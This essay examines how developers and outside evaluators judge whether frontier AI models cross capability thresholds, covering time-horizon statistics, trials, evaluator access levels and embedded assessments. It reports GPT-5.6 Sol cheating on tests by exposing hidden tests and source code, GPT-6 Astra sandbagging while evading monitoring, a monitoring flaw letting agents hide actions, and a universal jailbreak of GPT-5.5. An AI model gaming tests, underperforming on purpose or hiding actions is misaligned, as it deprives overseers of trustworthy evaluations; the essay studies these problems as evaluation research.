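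Suppose a suite has five tasks that take about 16 hours each, and a model solves all of them. Its true success rate on such tasks could still be as low as 55%, which would put its horizon just above 16 hours, or it could be 99%, which would put the horizon far beyond anything in the suite. More runs on the same five tasks can't distinguish the two cases well.

A ceiling weakens a claim that a model is below a threshold much more than a claim that it is above one. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so the model had very probably passed an 8-hour line. A 40-hour line would fall inside the interval, so the model could be on either side of it. At a 60-hour line, the interval would nominally rule out a crossing, but its upper end depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve, so a developer shouldn't rely on it.

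GPT-6 Astra hit a similar ceiling on a different measure, the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra nearly saturated the test suite, and gives only a rough range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Before the test, the same team's median prediction was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The whole range is above 7 minutes, so even this imprecise measurement is enough to show that Astra passed that level earlier than predicted.

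METR has tried to restore the upper bound by adding harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the 20 November update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Tasks like this again produce the failures METR needs for an upper bound, but people have to grade the results, which adds a new source of disagreement. In the update's full title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

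### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on how METR counted cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had run on the same scaffold.

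| How METR counted a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR's standard practice is to count a cheating run as a failure, since the model did not solve the task within the rules. But this may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task within the rules. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

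Excluding the cheating runs treats them as missing data. This would be fair if Sol cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, but nobody knows whether it did. Excluding them also left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a high horizon, which explains why the interval is so wide. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

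Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester drops those runs, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success. When the curve is flat, a difference of that size can change the estimated horizon by a large factor.

METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help. For a cybersecurity threshold, testers should examine the cheating separately, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment may itself be a sign of the ability they are testing for.

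METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those are reasonable grounds if the threshold is far away. But an argument from the trend assumes that the new model hasn't departed from it, and the test was supposed to check whether it had.

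A wide interval does not always prevent a verdict. METR had earlier estimated a horizon of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with the upper bound nearly five times the lower, but still judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. It had already found that incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the relevant dangers, and it saw no risk-critical change in the new model's architecture, training incentives or means of acting.

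### An estimate that straddles the line

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is two years of progress in one year, or twice the earlier pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models on a composite index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's broader judgement that the speed-up was about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

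Since both ranges include 2, whether the threshold has been crossed again depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the same report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Treating the interval around 1.9 as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. By the cost formula, that is enough to act on if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

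The interval covers only part of the uncertainty, however. According to thezvi, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models. The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. METR attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the threshold counts only that share, the pace is about 1.7 (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9), which is below the threshold. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that some of it came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

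The units are also a problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps as degrees Celsius do. If a point near the top of an index represents a smaller improvement than a point near the bottom, scores could rise 1.9 times as fast while ability rose more slowly than that. The reverse is equally possible. More data would make the scores more precise but would not show how much improvement each point represents.

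Staff surveys are not an adequate substitute for test scores. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR (2026), reviewing the company's risk report from February, had already found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions with poor calibration.

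### The biology trial of February 2026

Trials with people face the same statistical limits and usually have fewer observations. In February 2026, the research group Active Site published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

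So few people finished in either group that one or two more successes would have reversed the order, so the result doesn't show that the models didn't help. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two rates. The trial therefore could not exclude that AI nearly tripled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters.

The researchers got more information by pooling the results of the individual tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is in the opposite direction from the completion rates because it measures a different outcome. The interval includes a modest harm, no effect and a more than twofold benefit. If a developer had defined "significant help" as doubling a novice's chance of success, the trial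 would have neither established nor ruled out such help.

A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Easier tasks would also help, since an outcome that almost nobody reaches provides little information, but they would resemble the feared ability less. The trial is still better evidence about physical work than any written test. Its results make it unlikely that the models it used have a very large effect on typical tasks, but they can't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

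### Related tasks and flawed tasks

The formulas above assume that each attempt adds new information, but a model that solves a task once will often solve it every time. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the correlation between two runs on the same task is about 0.67. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of runs:

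effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

With six runs (m = 6) at each of twenty tasks, a tester has 120 runs but only about 28 effective ones. The margin of error around a 50% success rate grows from 9 percentage points to 19. A tester would therefore usually learn more from adding tasks than from repeating old ones. The Last Ones is an extreme case, because all its runs attack the same simulated network. Even a thousand runs would show only how well a model attacks that network, and a tester would need other networks to learn how well it attacks networks in general.

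Repeating a test narrows the interval around a model's score but does not remove errors caused by flawed tasks. Suppose a developer's threshold is 80% on a set of coding problems, and faulty marking rejects every correct answer to a tenth of them. A model that truly solves 85% would score about 77% and appear to be below the threshold. Lenient marking inflates scores instead. METR reported in March 2026 that many solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be good enough for the projects they were meant to fix.

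The human times used in the measurement can be flawed too. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as typical experts, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be. METR thinks its times are probably too long, since its testers know less about a task than someone who does that work every day.

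Naam compares the benchmark with records of real work inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The sources estimate task length differently, which probably explains part of the gap, but the gap is far too large to be sampling noise. A threshold for automated research based only on benchmark horizons could be triggered too early, even if the interval around the horizon were very narrow.

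### Testing many times and keeping the best result

In a large evaluation, some tests will give striking results by luck. If a model is safely below the threshold on twenty independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each test, but that makes it easier to miss a real crossing, which is a bad tradeoff when misses do more harm than false alarms. A developer can instead repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new runs.

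Repeating a test can mislead if the tester stops once the result is convenient. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time. A developer that runs it up to three times and accepts the first reassuring result will wrongly clear the model 49% of the time.

Elicitation can also make a score too high, because testers try many prompts and keep the best. Suppose ten prompts all give a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tries each one twenty times. The best of them will score about 67% on average, by chance. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of runs and measuring the model on another. METR does this by adjusting its scaffold on a small development set, then measuring the model on a separate, larger set of tasks.

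### A change in the model or a change in the test

When a new model scores higher than the last one, the tasks, scaffold, token budget or marking may also have changed. A tester can separate the effect of those changes from the model's improvement by running the old model under the new setup. Suppose the old model scored 40 under the old setup and the new model scores 60 under the new one. If the old model scores 55 under the new setup, at most 5 of the 20 points come from the model.

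METR (2026) followed this approach in January, when it replaced its task suite and the software that runs it. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals. This is good evidence that the two suites measure much the same thing, although wide intervals make this check easy to pass.

Individual figures could still move enough to change whether a model counts as having crossed a threshold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's original results for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%. In the October data file, the 50% figure had hardly changed, at 4.9 hours, but the 80% figure was 49 minutes. Between the two readings, METR had changed its suite and corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Opus 4.5 would therefore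 have crossed a threshold of 30 minutes at 80% reliability without any change to the model.

The estimated speed of progress also rose. METR had previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new suite, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. The new suite added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, so it could measure differences between strong models more clearly than the old one. A developer that uses such a trend to set its alert level should recalculate the level whenever the test changes.

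The people who take part in a trial can also change, which is less obvious. In early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools. Developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

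Both later intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, and that the true gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment because of selection effects. The mix of participants and tasks changed between the two rounds along with the tools, so METR could not attribute the difference in results to better AI alone.

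## What an evaluator must be able to see

An outside evaluator faces the same measurement problems as a developer and is also limited to what the developer provides. Because a model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than a success, evaluator access matters most when a developer wants outsiders to confirm that a model has not crossed a capability threshold.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. It calls model access black-box when evaluators can only send prompts and read the responses, grey-box when they can also see some of the model's internal workings or train it further, and white-box when they can inspect and alter all of those workings. The paper is meant to give companies, evaluators and policymakers a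 common vocabulary, but its categories also help with the narrower question of whether a particular model could have crossed a capability threshold.

### What each kind of access adds

An evaluator who has only the public product can test the model only with its safeguards in place, and request limits may prevent them from doing enough runs for a reliable result. Even with pre-release access and higher limits, a failure still has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, it may have refused, a filter may have blocked its answer, or the evaluator may have used the wrong prompts. An evaluator who sees only prompts and replies can report confidently what the model did but can't conclude that a more skilled attacker would also fail.

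To rule out safeguards as one explanation for a model's failure, evaluators need to test a helpful-only version with the classifiers switched off. Classifiers are separate programs that screen prompts and answers.

A record of the model's reasoning shows how it failed. A model that chose a sensible approach and got stuck near the end is probably closer to the threshold than one that never understood the task, although both score zero. The record may also show that the model gave up early or held back on purpose. A record without such signs is weaker evidence that the model tried its best, because GPT-6 Astra underperformed without being detected in some tests when researchers told it to evade monitoring.

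Earlier checkpoints, or snapshots, let evaluators judge a model by its best version instead of its last. They matter most for thresholds that apply during development, such as OpenAI's Critical level, because a test of the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened long before the final checkpoint that outside evaluators usually get.

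Information about the training data can help evaluators judge how much to trust a score. If the test questions were in the data, a high score may reflect memory and be a false alarm. If the developer removed texts about dangerous pathogens, a low score on that subject is easier to believe, though the model might still infer the missing knowledge or look it up. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had given evaluators more than an outline of its data, such as the topics it had excluded.

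Grey-box access can reveal rare abilities because it may include log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Suppose the dangerous answer to a question is five tokens long, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.05. Their product is 0.0001, so the model would give this answer about once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read log-probabilities can calculate its probability from a single pass through the text. This works only when the evaluator knows which answer to look for, so it is of little use on a long hacking task that a model could complete in many ways.

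Evaluators with grey-box access may also be able to train the model on the kind of task being tested. In AISI's sandbagging exercise, such training restored hidden abilities more reliably than prompting did. Failure after good training is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than failure after good prompting, because poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance are less likely explanations.

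White-box access also lets evaluators see the model's activations, which are its internal signals as it runs, and its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the result. Evaluators can search the activations for signs of deception or alter them to see whether a hidden ability appears. Studies of openly available models suggest that these methods uncover abilities that prompting misses. In January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, so its value there was still extrapolated from open models. Even with the weights, no one can list everything a model can do just by inspecting them.

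Employees can tell evaluators things that no test of the model would reveal, such as whether a stronger version exists, which tools worked best in-house, and which tests the company abandoned. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff "help you find your blind spots". This knowledge is essential for Anthropic's sabotage threshold, because test transcripts don't show how much people rely on a model.

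Evaluators need time to use their access. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they seldom have time to build a new test or to fix and rerun one that went wrong.

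Evaluators who stop too early can mistake exploitable flaws for harmless ones. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can act on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers at first believed that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time.

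### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues combine the kinds of access into three levels. The last column of the table shows how the levels apply to a model that fails its tests.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What a failure would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning records and the option to switch off filters | An outline of the training topics, and statements about the company's own results | Good prompting did not bring out the ability |
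| AL2 | Also log-probabilities and further training | Also tool settings and a detailed account of the company's test methods | Further training did not bring it out either |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and custom training methods | Also full internal reports, test transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | Inspection of the model and of the company's evidence revealed no sign of it |

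Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. Even AL1 therefore allows more time than outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significantly more capable models, and AL3 for step changes where the decision to release depends on the results. This is circular in the same way as a rule that requires testing only for "significantly more capable" models. If a developer wrongly believes that an update is minor, it will offer evaluators the level of access least likely to reveal the mistake. A developer could avoid this by letting evaluators move up a level whenever their first results are surprising or unclear.

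One kind of access also can't fully replace another. A complete description of the training data won't reveal a hidden behaviour that shows only in the activations, and a thousand pages of internal reports are of little use to a team with three days to read them. But more of one kind can sometimes make up for a lack of another. For example, evaluators who can see log-probabilities can get a precise result from fewer runs, which helps when time is short.

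The same month, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit of a company can give. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

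Even white-box access to a model may not show evaluators whether a company has crossed a capability threshold, because the company may be using a stronger model internally. The evaluators could correctly conclude that the model they received is below the threshold although the company has already crossed it. They could discover this only by looking beyond that model, for instance by examining computing records or interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, since a new tool or checkpoint can make it out of date within days.

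The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all test models and would gain work and influence from wider access. Their argument that more access supports stronger claims doesn't depend on who makes it, but their view that the risks are manageable deserves more scrutiny.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI had enough access to GPT-5.5 to show that the model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. It learned less about the safeguards OpenAI had built to keep ordinary users from using this ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards, after six hours of work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and its own testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks,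 but AISI wasn't able to test that version properly.

AISI's work therefore supports the claim that attackers could have broken an earlier configuration. For the configuration released to the public, readers have only OpenAI's assurance, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI responded adequately to the model's abilities. Breaking the earlier version took six hours, so even a few more days with the final one might have been very informative.

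AISI has access to OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement. The public learned about both the jailbreak and the missing test, but Transformer points out that a company has no obligation to follow an evaluator's advice. OpenAI decided when to release the model and whether its own fix was good enough.

METR had unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not produce a robust time horizon, because even with this access it had no clear way to count the runs in which the model cheated. It concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold partly from scores that OpenAI had shared, so an outside conclusion can depend on a developer's choice of evidence even when the evaluator does its own testing. METR published all three of its estimates and its doubts about them, so readers can see how little they can rely on the figures.

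### The summer reviews inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to examine how it monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

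The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide many of their actions from the monitoring system. Evaluators with access only to the model would have had little chance of finding them, because the weaknesses were in the company's own systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. With GPT-5.5, too, outsiders found a fault and had to trust that it had been fixed.

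OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how much is missing. The groups expected more openness in later evaluations.

The investigators in a separate inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in had broad information but very little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two people from METR and one from another nonprofit first had two days on site, and further invitations brought the total to six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents'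 output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced the first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses their internal workings.

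| Evaluator | Subject | Who chooses the questions | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Apollo and OpenAI agree on the claims, models and periods | Two reports by Apollo, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR, within that run and the agreed access | Findings under OpenAI's general rules for publication |
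| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce, among the tests and models that OpenAI makes available | A report by Transluce, without results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Goodfire and OpenAI's researchers, who are the main audience | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces the longest engagement described so far, with a team of six embedded at OpenAI for four months. The team can see much more than prompts and replies. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, lists access to relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning records, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically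 infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. thezvi also quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that an internal model did far better with different tools. If OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

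Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will work on site for six weeks from early December. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw reasoning records, selected tests and many transcripts. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

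If Transluce found in a capability assessment that an internal-only model had an alarming ability, the restriction on such models would prevent Transluce from telling the public, even though OpenAI was already using the model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority would know. But the public would depend on that committee or OpenAI to disclose the problem.

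In its first assessment, METR can set its own priorities within its assigned training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The assessment could miss a worrying behaviour that arose in a different run. The two organisations have agreed in principle on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet agreed on its scope.

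The terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Von Arx notes that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. In October, METR had described a more demanding standard, in which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He suspects that OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration, may discourage other staff from speaking freely.

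OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors have access to some of its most sensitive tools and models and can ask to speak to more employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September agreement in which it promised independent assessments of its safety controls. The programme may well fulfil that promise.

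The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published before these agreements, also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with a variety of outside testers. A company can lead its industry on external testing and still give evaluators too little access for the claims it wants them to support.

In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned the restrictions could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. This is especially likely for Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove that claim, but to support it Apollo would need records from nearly all internal use, including the periods and models outside the agreed scope.

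The November agreements mostly concern alignment and safeguards. They won't establish whether a model can help a novice make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack on its own, but they are indirectly relevant to such questions. If Apollo found that models could hide their reasoning from monitors, a low score on a dangerous-capability test would be less reassuring. A developer that has already placed a model above a threshold also needs to know whether its monitoring works.

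### Anthropic's access arrangements

METR had worked inside Anthropic before Dario Amodei made the original pledge of employee-level access in September. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, one of METR's testers spent three weeks embedded there, trying to work out how a malicious version of Claude could start running inside the company without anyone noticing. This was part of a study METR conducted with the cooperation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

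METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's AI research bears more directly on a capability threshold. METR's estimate rose when it included newer internal models, so testers with access only to public models would have placed the company further below its threshold. METR was also able to publish an estimate close to that threshold, which is some evidence of its independence.

Neither project shows that evaluators now have continuous, employee-level access. The three-week exercise preceded the pledge and had one specific task, and the November report was about the pace of research. To judge whether Anthropic has kept its promise, outsiders would need to see terms like those Transluce published: which models and records the evaluators may see, which staff they may talk to, and what Anthropic may remove from their reports.

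### What the law requires

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code says this may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these terms as AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively, but accept that others may read the Code differently. They also warn that following best practice isn't necessarily enough to comply.

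When outside evaluators monitor a model after release, the Code requires signatories to give them the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the security risks and costs are similar. The Code also requires companies to give evaluation teams training data and past test results where these are appropriate for the risk and the method. A developer could therefore argue that a particular test doesn't need them.

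The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

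These are the Commission's rights, and a nonprofit evaluator can't invoke them on its own behalf. But these rights weaken a developer's bargaining position, because the Commission could later look at what the developer refused to show a voluntary evaluator.

American law gives evaluators less access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third parties took part in their risk assessments, but does not specify what access those parties must have. CAISI and AISI work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. Illinois has introduced audit requirements. An audit can reveal that a company skipped a test its own policy required, but it can show whether a model has crossed a threshold only if the auditors are allowed to examine the test closely or repeat it.

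### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to give outsiders everything they ask for. A helpful-only model could assist a cyberattack, and a list of working jailbreaks would be useful to criminals. A skilled evaluator may be able to infer details of a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities. White-box access could reveal more, in extreme cases perhaps even the weights, which would be dangerous if leaked.

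AI companies also fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report mentioned in The Straits Times. METR and Apollo work with several developers, and an evaluator could carry a useful idea from one to the next without meaning to. Outside testing also takes staff time, because someone has to create secure accounts, escort visitors and explain internal systems. A longer evaluation may delay a release.

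Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of these risks. Developers can let evaluators run grey-box and some white-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. They can also set accounts to expire automatically, limit each person to the information needed for the task, and log every action. Companies in other industries use confidentiality agreements and separate reading rooms for the same purpose. A dedicated liaison and standard contract terms would reduce the demands on staff.

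The evidence for this comes mostly from analogies with other industries, and some of the proposed privacy tools are still too inefficient for large models. But the pilot by METR and Redwood shows that the simplest precautions are practical. Two outsiders examined sensitive code under escort, on devices that stayed in the building, and found weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed.

Security is a good reason to keep evaluators on the developer's devices and to remove technical details from public reports. It is a weaker reason to let the developer choose which employees evaluators may interview, because evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements. A developer could answer that, in an unrestricted interview, an evaluator who will soon test a rival's model may learn secrets unrelated to the evaluation. As a compromise, evaluators could choose whom to interview, and the developer could name subjects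 that are off limits.

The strongest reason to limit publication is to contain dangerous knowledge. If a model gave useful instructions for making a pathogen, nobody outside a small group should read the transcript. Evaluators can still publish their verdict, a general account of their methods, and a description of what they left out. Under the summer pilot's terms, OpenAI could even keep the public from knowing that something had been redacted, which is hard to justify as a way to contain dangerous knowledge.

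Independence also depends on money and careers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from the companies they audit. They also want standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's new protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's position shows why these safeguards matter. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work for OpenAI. Such work may make models safer, but it is a poor basis for an independent verdict on them.

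A developer gives up very little by letting evaluators describe the restrictions they worked under. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of its agreement. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. In a capability assessment, evaluators with this right could disclose that they asked for a helpful-only version of the model and never received it. Readers would then know not to take low scores as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

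## How a developer decides that a threshold has been met

The developer decides whether its own model has reached a capability threshold, though outside evaluators can publish what they find. The developer has to turn test scores, expert opinions and forecasts into a yes or a no. It also has to choose how strong the evidence must be before it accepts either answer.

### Who makes the decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model has met a threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, specialist teams tested the model and summarised the results in a report. A separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised the report, and the company consulted outside experts on the final results. The two executives then decided.

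Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied at the time, required the executives to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of a decision to release a model before going ahead. The trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy. Under version 3.4, the executives approve each Risk Report and then promptly inform the board and the trust, which have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

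The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear, so the same person helps define the threshold and judge whether a model has met it.

At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At both companies, the people who decide know more about the model than any outsider and can act on the same day, but they also run the business that would bear the cost of deciding that a threshold has been met.

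### Treating a model as over the line

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic expected that it might be unable to show this for a long time, even for models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

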